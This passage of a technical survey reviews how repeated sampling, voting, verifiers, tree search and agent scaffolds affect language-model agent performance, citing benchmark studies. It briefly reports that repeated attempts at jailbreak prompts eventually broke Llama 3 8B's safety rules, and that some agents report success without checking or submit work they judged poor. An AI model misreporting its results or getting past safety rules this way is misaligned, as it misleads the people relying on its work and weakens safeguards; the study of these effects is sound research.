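Models also call tools when they would do better without them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tested models on questions they could already answer without tools. Access to tools lowered Gemini 3's average score on these questions by about 11 percent, which the paper attributes to the unnecessary text the calls added to the context.

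The descriptions of a large set of tools fill part of the model's context window before it starts work. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's guidance in which the descriptions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens. It is less clear whether the number of tools by itself lowers accuracy. *ToolDreamer* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 with between 10 and 128 tools and found that performance held steady until Qwen3 ran out of context beyond 50 tools and GPT-4.1 reached its provider's limit of 128. But *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that several models completed fewer tasks as irrelevant tools were added, and *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which performance clearly declined as the number of tools rose from 1 to 11,100.

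Similarity between tools may explain part of the disagreement. The extra tools in the *ToolDreamer* test were chosen at random, so most of them were probably easy to rule out. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) looked at libraries of small scientific tools and found that growing from 100 to 500 tools brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Two thermodynamic calculators in such a library may differ only in their input assumptions, so a search for one can easily return the other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a result in the same direction from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 percent. This is weaker evidence because the company reported the result itself.

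Retrieving more text involves a similar trade-off. A longer list of results is more likely to include the right one, but it also includes more wrong or irrelevant ones. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that with 100 retrieved items in the context, the right one was almost always among them, but accuracy dropped by 10 to 16 points and token costs rose tenfold.

Models also cite misleading search results. On BrowseComp-Plus, only 32 percent of the documents Claude Sonnet 4 cited with keyword search were among the verified evidence, compared with 52 percent with embedding search. GPT-4.1's stated confidence with keyword search was also far too high, differing from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on the benchmark's measure. Every run in that comparison used retrieval, so the comparison can't show whether the retrieved text caused the overconfidence or the model would have been as confident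 without it.

Tools can fail to help on long tasks too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models make a series of edits and measured the damage to the documents at the end. Four models did worse when they could read and write files and run code than when they wrote out the edited document themselves, with an average of 6 percent more degradation. The difference was 3 percent for GPT-5.4, the best of the four. With tools, the models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and processed two to five times as many input tokens, which may have made it harder to keep track of the document. The scaffold was basic, and the test left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where code execution would have helped most.

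## Repeated attempts, voting and checking

Better tools and documents raise the odds that a single attempt succeeds. An engineer can also keep the same prompt and tools and use more inference compute on the task, by having the model make several attempts or work longer on one.

### Four ways to spend the compute

Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic problem five times and gives 18, 24, 18, 17 and 18. A majority vote returns 18, the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The method needs no checker, but a program must be able to compare the answers. Two correct patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common, so counting identical patches would not work.

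Best-of-n sampling also makes n independent attempts, but a verifier scores each one and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier can be a set of tests, a proof checker, or a model that grades answers. A hybrid of the two methods adds up the verifier's scores for all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

Tree search applies the verifier to unfinished attempts. In beam search, a common form, the model might write 16 versions of the first step of a solution. The verifier scores them, the program keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. The process repeats until the solutions are complete. Most of the compute then goes to promising partial solutions, provided that the verifier scores them accurately.

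In revision, the model writes an answer, criticises it or reads an error message, and writes a new version. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, T rounds of self-criticism take 2T calls to the model. The rounds must run one after another, whereas voting and best-of-n can run all their attempts at once.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Let p be the probability that one attempt solves a task. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

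1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability 0.05, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40, in ten attempts and 1 − 0.95^100, or 0.994, in a hundred.

Scores on real benchmarks rise more slowly because p varies between tasks. Suppose a model averages 5 percent with one attempt on each of two 100-task benchmarks. In the first, p is 0.05 for every task. In the second, p is 0.4 for ten tasks, 0.025 for forty and 0.0001 for fifty.

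| Attempts per task | Coverage, equal tasks | Coverage, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 47.3% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 54.8% |

On the mixed benchmark, ten attempts are enough to solve nearly all the easy tasks, and a few hundred are enough for the medium-difficulty ones. Any further improvement has to come from tasks that the model solves once in 10,000 tries. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same plateau in practice, with each new problem often taking exponentially more compute to solve once the easy ones run out.

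Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in small models' attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts failed fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. But average coverage followed a power law, with −log(coverage) roughly equal to a·k^(−b) for constants a and b. They proved that such a law appears when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero, so that the benchmark has enough nearly impossible tasks. When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

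In an experiment with prompts designed to make models break their safety rules, coverage on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law allows. This exception fits the explanation, because every prompt eventually worked and there were no nearly impossible cases to slow the average down.

### Recognising the right attempt

Coverage, like any pass@k score, translates into performance only if something can pick out the right attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which established repeated sampling as a research topic of its own, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on tasks with and without automatic checkers.

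SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, with tests to check the solutions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt per task and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. In the same scaffold, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39. Repeated sampling is therefore a natural baseline for other uses of the same compute, such as an automatic search for a better scaffold.

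On MATH, a set of competition problems, the attempts end in a number or formula and no program can check the reasoning. Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by the score of a separate grading model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the best result from these methods rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Most of the extra coverage came from problems the model solved once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, too rarely for the correct answer to win a vote.

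The successes probably came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier word problems and found correct reasoning in 96 of them. A better verifier would therefore have had soundly reasoned solutions to select.

Voting can still help without a reliable checker, though most of the gain comes in the first few dozen attempts. *StarOR* (2026) tested it on OptMATH, where a model turns a word problem into an optimization program. The scaffold ran the programs, discarded those that crashed, and took the most common result. Going from two attempts to 32 raised accuracy from 12.5 percent to 24.9 percent and used about 16 times as many tokens.

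Tests are imperfect verifiers too. SWE-bench's tests include some that the developers wrote for their own fix. A programmer with an open bug wouldn't have those yet, so the 56 percent is an upper limit on what they could expect from the same attempts. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch. On CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, the tests rejected some known correct solutions for 35 of the 122 problems the researchers could examine.

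Accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones, because each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If a model never solves a task but each attempt has a 2 percent chance of passing the tests anyway, a hundred attempts will produce at least one false success 87 percent of the time. *TestJack* (2026) audited attempts that had passed the tests of several coding benchmarks. It rejected 7.6 percent of them on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro and 53.6 percent on SWE-Marathon, although the last figure comes from only 28 passing attempts. A proof checker is much less likely to accept a wrong answer, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended one.

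### Why copies of one model make poor voters

If three workers are each right on 70 percent of tasks and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 78 percent. If all three fail on the same tasks, the vote is right on 70 percent, the same as a single worker.

Copies of one model are close to the second case. Their attempts at a task are independent draws, but a task that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them. If p is 0.05, a hundred attempts almost certainly include a success, but only about five will be right and the other 95 will outvote them. Adding voters makes success nearly certain on tasks where p is above one half and failure nearly certain where it is below. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are all different, as they may be when the answer is a number, but models often repeat the same mistake.

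Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, measured how far such failures overlap. They created 30 workers by running two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, five times with each of three kinds of feedback between rounds of revision. All 30 workers attempted the same 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with up to four rounds per task. On 23 of the tasks (42 percent), at least half of the workers failed, so a majority vote could not have been right. On at least one task, all 30 failed.

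The researchers counted which workers had solved each task and worked out what a vote could have achieved; the workers did not vote on patches. The vote's error rate was 42 percent, compared with 36 percent for the average worker, because the group mixed a strong model with a weak one. Voting among copies of the same model would have made almost no difference. Among the Sonnet workers alone, the vote failed on 14.5 percent of tasks and the average worker on 14.7 percent. Among the Haiku workers, the figures were 54.5 and 56.5 percent.

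The pool had very little diversity. Both models came from one company and ran at a low-randomness setting, and the kind of feedback made no detectable difference. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say the pool was effectively closer to two configurations than six. The result is good evidence against voting among copies of one model on code, but it can't show whether models from different developers fail on different tasks.

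### When search and revision backfire

Tree search relies on the verifier much more than best-of-n does, so the verifier's mistakes harm it more. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. It sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

Beam search beat best-of-n with a small budget but often fell behind with a larger one, and on easy questions more search lowered accuracy. This happened because the search found solutions that the verifier overrated, including some padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. Beam search consistently helped on moderately hard questions, but no method made much progress on the hardest level.

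When the model revised a correct answer, it made it wrong about 38 percent of the time. Snell and colleagues therefore kept every draft and used a verifier or a vote to choose among them. Revising then did slightly better than making the same number of separate attempts. Using all the compute for revision worked best on easy questions, probably because the first draft was already nearly right. Hard questions did best with a mixture of revisions and separate attempts, since a fresh attempt may try another approach.

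Choosing the method by difficulty could match or beat best-of-n with a quarter of the compute, for instance with 64 samples instead of 256. That comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate the difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. The gain is also only partly one for a fixed model, because Snell and colleagues trained a separate model as the verifier and fine-tuned a copy of PaLM 2 to revise answers after prompting alone had not produced useful revisions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later showed that, with such methods and a trained verifier, a model with 1 billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question.

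More recent agents can revise without special training, but working longer still doesn't reliably help them. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents continue whenever they tried to stop, until they had used a set number of tokens. On web-search tasks, Qwen3-235B rose from 5.1 percent at 64,000 tokens to 20.1 percent at 112,000, then slipped to 18.1 percent at 128,000. On tasks that required many tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9 percent at 64,000 tokens to 30.3 percent at 128,000. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores but did not prevent the eventual decline.

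The coding agents in the study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did much less damage. At most 2.9 percent of their later rounds made the code worse, though more than half of Haiku's later rounds left its test results unchanged. Their loop stopped as soon as the tests passed, so these agents, unlike those that had to keep working, could not spoil a finished solution.

### Agents that judge their own attempts

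Most work outside coding and formal mathematics has no tests, so the model may have to check its own answers. Li and colleagues gave five models four attempts at each task. Each model then compared its attempts two at a time and kept the winner.

| Model | Search: one attempt | Search: model's pick of four | Search: any of four right | Coding: one attempt | Coding: model's pick of four | Coding: any of four right |
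|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 10.8% | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 18.6% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 29.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.6% | 32.7% | 38.2% | 23.8% | 34.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.6% | 18.6% | 22.6% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the gap between the model's pick and the coverage, and conclude that extra attempts do not consistently bring meaningful gains. Their figures for search and coding are more encouraging, because the model's pick captured at least half of the possible improvement over a single attempt in eight of the ten cases.

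Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge did not close the gap. It generally did worse than the models did when judging their own work, and it rejected some correct work even when there was only one attempt to assess. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may find its own way of working easier to follow.

How the judge compares the attempts also matters. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), the OPPO AI Agent Team got its best results by showing the judge all the attempts together, and found that more varied attempts helped. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes a method in which the model grades pairs of its own attempts on a scale of 20 letters. The scaffold averages the grades, weighting each letter by the probability the model gives it, and repeats the evaluation six times per pair. This method improved results on all six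 benchmarks tested. On a subset of BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, it closed about 70 percent of the gap between the score from a single attempt and the score from always choosing the best of three.

### Tasks that score every attempt

Some tasks are graded by a score, such as a program's speed, instead of pass or fail. An automatic scorer can always find the best attempt, but each extra attempt still adds less on average. If five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4, the expected best of two chosen at random is 7.1, and the best of all five is 9. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best is above the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

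In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 Qwen3.8-27B agents on each of 12 long tasks, including fast code for graphics chips, formal proofs and software exploits. The agents worked separately for 12 hours. The best of 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain achieved by the best of 100. Longer sessions helped even less. On one machine-learning task, the average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

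Agents did better when they could share their findings. Wang and colleagues formed ten teams of ten agents, gave each team a shared message board, and kept the best team's result. This beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scores were 27 percent higher on average across all 12. On the hardest proof task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. They also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. It did worse than the ten teams on all four, since it produced only one result to choose from.

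Repeated attempts help less when a model's results are already consistent. GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, scored high on these tasks and its scores varied little from run to run, so extra runs helped little. For the same money, teams of the smaller Qwen model beat the best of five GPT-5.6-sol runs on four of the eight tasks where they could be compared.

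## Agent scaffolds and workflow design

Every repeated attempt runs inside a control program, and the design of that program also affects how often a single attempt succeeds. Most agents use a version of the loop from *ReAct* (2022), in which the model writes a thought before each action and receives the result before choosing the next one. This lets it respond to what it finds. If a search for the web shop's page-counting function turns up nothing, the model can try another name, whereas a fixed list of commands would go on to the editing step without having found the file.

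The written thoughts may matter less than the loop itself. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on AlfWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, and found that the gains came from solved examples that closely resembled the new task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. Even small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected the results. An agent still needs the loop because a model can't know what a command will print until the command has run.

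### What each part prevents

A loop and a Linux shell are enough for an agent, but ordinary shell commands suit models badly. Some print thousands of irrelevant lines, and others change a file without showing the result. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, wrote a small set of commands for models to use instead. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7 percent when it wrote a patch straight from retrieved files, 11.0 percent with a loop and a plain shell, and 18.0 percent with the full SWE-agent scaffold. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

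| Part of the scaffold | Failure it prevents | Change tested | Solved (18.0% with the full scaffold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that replaces a range of lines and shows the result | Rewriting a whole file to change a few lines, or editing blind | Removed | 10.3% |
| Syntax check that rejects faulty edits | One broken edit leading to a string of failed repairs | Removed | 15.0% |
| Search that lists up to 50 matches, or asks for a narrower query | Reading through every match until the budget runs out | Matches shown one by one | 12.0% |
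| File viewer that shows 100 lines at a time | Long files crowding the context | Whole file shown | 12.7% |
| Shortening of all but the last five outputs to one line each | Outdated file contents filling the context | Full history kept | 15.0% |

One percentage point is three tasks, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. A badly designed tool can be worse than none, since the agent solved more tasks with no special search command (15.7 percent) than with the badly designed one. Cutting output too far also lowered the score, to 14.3 percent with a 30-line viewer.

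The syntax check helps because errors tend to accumulate. The agent made at least one failed edit in just over half of the runs on the full benchmark. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance dropped to 57.2 percent after one failure.

Shortening outputs is not enough for longer tasks. When the context is nearly full, a scaffold can replace the early exchange with a summary, which lets the work continue but may lose a detail that matters later. To guard against that loss, the agent can keep a memory outside the context, usually in files, where it saves its plans, decisions and test results to read back when it needs them.

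Many coding agents maintain a to-do list because planning keeps them from forgetting the later parts of a job. But a plan can also commit an agent to a poor approach. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

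Completion checks are meant to keep agents from stopping too early. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. These models often stop with files missing, repeat one action until the budget ends, or report success without checking. When the model says it has finished, Mingbird runs checks on the working folder and rejects the claim if they fail. On 18 tasks not used to design the scaffold, switching off five of its six completion measures lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting equivalent instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference.

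Other parts of Mingbird did less. Wang and Huang wrote tasks that were each designed to trigger one mechanism. Two mechanisms changed how the agent worked without a detectable effect on the score, three never triggered, and one removed the information it was meant to protect. Few developers test their scaffolds this closely, so other elaborate scaffolds may well contain parts that do nothing.

A sub-agent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that handles a side task, such as searching a large codebase. It returns only its findings, so the dead ends of the search don't fill the main agent's context. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, where adding a search sub-agent raised several models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points.

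### A fixed workflow against a free agent

SWE-agent lets the model choose every command. *Agentless* (2024) removes that choice, and the control program takes the model through the same stages on every bug:

1. The model names the suspicious files, then the relevant classes and functions within them, then the lines to change.
2. It drafts 40 patches.
3. It writes a test that should reproduce the bug.
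4. The program keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, prefers those that pass the new test, and submits the most common one.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human developers, GPT-4o solved 23.2 percent with SWE-agent and 38.8 percent with Agentless. Part of the difference comes from repeated attempts, since SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. *Agentless* gives a breakdown for SWE-bench Lite, where SWE-agent solved 18.3 percent and Agentless 32.0 percent. Agentless solved 26.7 percent with four patches per bug instead of 40, and 25.7 percent with 40 patches and a majority vote but no tests. Either reducing the sampling or removing the tests alone therefore lowered the score by 5 to 6 of the 14 points, and the fixed workflow probably accounts for much of the rest.

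SWE-agent may also have been a poor match for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues had tuned it on GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher with it on Lite (18.3 percent against 18.0). It also cost more than Agentless, at $2.53 per task compared with $0.70.

The fixed workflow's advantage nearly vanished with the next strong model. In results Guo and colleagues collected for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scored 50.8 percent, a simple loop with a shell and an editing tool scored 49.0, and OpenHands, a fuller open-source agent with a browser and a Python environment, scored 53.0. The survey's range for this model is much wider, starting at 33.6 percent, but the lowest score belongs to a version of the model released four months earlier.

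The best result in that group, 53.6 percent, came from PatchPilot, another workflow that people had planned in advance. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless cannot improve its diagnosis or patches when every patch fails the tests, and adds a refinement stage for such cases. Agentless also did worse than the leading commercial agents on bug reports that gave no clue to the fault's location, where an agent's freedom to keep searching helps most.

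### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds

The opposite approach is to give the model a shell and very little else. mini-SWE-agent does this in about 100 lines of Python and leaves nearly all the planning to the model. Guo and colleagues compare it with richer scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and report a range of 73.2 to 77.6 percent for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". That range mixes two models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer open scaffold | Difference |
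|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% (shell and editing tools) | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 points |

Opus 4.5's scores with the two scaffolds differ by four tasks out of 500. Its mini-SWE-agent score comes from a run with extended reasoning. With medium reasoning, the same scaffold scored 74.4 percent, so changing the reasoning setting made three times as much difference as changing the scaffold. The runs come from different sources and may differ in other settings too.

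Minimal scaffolds do worse on tasks that require long interaction with a computer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks agents to install software, read logs and repair systems from the command line. GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent there with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on the leaderboard with results from at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. On WebArena, where the agent operates websites, GPT-4o scored between 19.2 and 54.6 percent depending on the scaffold. The scaffold has more influence on web tasks than on work with a folder of code because a web page has to be converted to text or an image before the model can use it.

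Leaderboards overstate the gain from a typical improvement. Teams choose which results to submit and tune their scaffolds to the benchmark, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as entries are added. Some of the top scaffolds also came from automatic search. Better scaffolds may also use much more computing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9 percent with a scaffold that read a median of 79,000 tokens per attempt, and 76.4 percent with one that read 755,000.

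The largest reported gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models through shared scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 34 percent with the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent. SWE-agent is built to repair code, while the generalist scaffold has to handle many kinds of task. The open coding scaffolds that Guo and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 7.5 points on the full benchmark. Most of the 34-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably comes from a badly matched scaffold, and an engineer who already uses a reasonable coding agent shouldn't expect to gain nearly as much.

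Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, two runs per task and a limit of 50 steps:

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: no retries, no shortening of the context | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved: shortened context, simpler tool descriptions, retries after tool failures | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full: also self-checks, detection of repeated actions, and a return to earlier states after errors | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

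The full scaffold added 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model under any one scaffold changed the score by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable models. But they picked three models with nearly equal scores, so the differences between models were bound to be small. Their baseline was also weaker than most working agents, since it did not retry failed tool calls. Guo and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent reached 78.2 percent with GPT-5.4 on the whole benchmark, far above the full scaffold's 63.5 percent. The gap may exist because the 100 tasks were harder than average, or because the step limit cut off runs that would have succeeded. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that fixing a poor scaffold raises scores than that improving a good one can add 10 points.

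Small models seem to depend on the scaffold most. Wang and Huang ran four open models on 18 tasks each. Their scaffold, Mingbird, averaged 0.886, while three other open scaffolds averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, at about 2 billion weights, nearly all the runs in the other scaffolds ended within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety. Part of the gap again comes from how well each scaffold suits the test conditions. The other scaffolds were built for large cloud models and Unix-like systems, whereas Wang and Huang designed Mingbird for small models on Windows. They also wrote the tasks.

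### A pre-registered test on general tasks

Most of this evidence concerns code, and most of it comes from people with a scaffold to promote. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, three times each, with three scaffolds:

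- a ReAct loop;
- a team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews the progress;
- a planner that writes a complete plan without tools, followed by a fresh run that carries it out.

A fault in Anthropic's service ended some of the Claude runs, so Starace calculated the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold both with and without those runs.

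| Model | Level 1, affected attempts removed | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, affected attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The study's headline result is a 28-point gain for Opus on the Level 2 questions, from 56 percent with ReAct to 84 percent with the three-role team. The gain halves if the affected attempts are counted as failures instead of being left out. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per Level 2 question and the plan-first scaffold averaged 6.4,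 and at least some of that difference probably comes from moving around in a browser.

Only the three-role team and the plan-first scaffold had identical tools, and neither was better for every model. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0 percent with the plan-first scaffold and 75.2 percent with the team. On Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6 percent with the plan-first scaffold, about half its score with its best scaffold. Haiku may have written poor plans, or had trouble following them in a fresh context. Starace had expected planning first to help most when a question came with a document to read, but the data did not support this.

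All five models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, mainly to save money. A model that reasons before acting already does some of the planner's work, so a separate planning stage might add less in normal use.

### Vendors' own scaffolds

METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, coding agents whose scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, do better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would need. It compared Claude Code with a ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is more elaborate than a ReAct loop. Before every action, it calls the model once for advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals.

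METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Earlier, smaller tests with other models had not shown major improvements either. Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens.

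The test conditions may have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. Companies build them for work alongside a person who checks in and answers questions, but METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script but did not print the answers.

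Other results are mixed on whether a model does better with its vendor's own scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 55.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code and 45.9 percent with the benchmark's standard scaffold. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the vendor's scaffold gave the lowest score that Guo and colleagues report for each of two leading models. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent with Claude Code and up to 76.4 percent with other scaffolds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4 percent with Google's Gemini CLI and up to 80.2 percent with others.

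When a vendor's scaffold does win, the reason may be how the model was trained. Developers now train models on long tasks inside a scaffold, and the model gets used to that scaffold's commands, file formats and ways of reporting errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an open example, in which the developers simplified the Agentless workflow and used reinforcement learning to train the model on the repair step. In a comparison between an Agentless-style workflow and a free loop, that training would give the workflow an advantage. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's variant of GPT-5, would use the Codex scaffold much better than the ordinary GPT-5 it tested, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

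It is hard to tell how much a vendor's scaffold adds. For Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent with its own scaffold, against 77.6 percent with OpenHands. Guo and colleagues attribute leads of this size to scaffold decisions such as prompts, the choice among several attempts and the amount of compute. The model's familiarity with Anthropic's scaffold from training could produce the same lead, and public results cannot separate the two explanations. A new scaffold for a fixed model should therefore stay close to the tools and formats the model already knows, or it may lose some of the benefit of that training.

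### Several agents on one task

A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from three developers and six benchmarks. They kept the tools, the task prompts and the total computing budget the same. In the independent design, the agents work alone and a last step joins their outputs together. In the centralised design, an orchestrator hands out the work and reviews it. Agents in the decentralised design debate with each other, and the hybrid design has both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents. The table gives average scores for three of the five designs:

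| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

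Kim and colleagues report these changes relative to the single agent, and they range from +80.8 percent for the centralised group on finance to −70.0 percent for independent agents on planning. The average across all benchmarks and designs was −0.3 percent. Debate did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66.4 percent) and web research (34.7 percent), but no group beat the single agent on bug repair or planning.

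Records of the runs show why the finance and planning results differed so much. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn did not study any of them in enough depth. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised group used up its budget on messages between agents, with one looking up the recipe, a second checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third doing the crafting.

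The independent design did badly partly because it joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so its scores are weak evidence about best-of-n sampling. The bug-repair and command-line results are less certain than the others because each configuration ran on only 20 tasks from those benchmarks.

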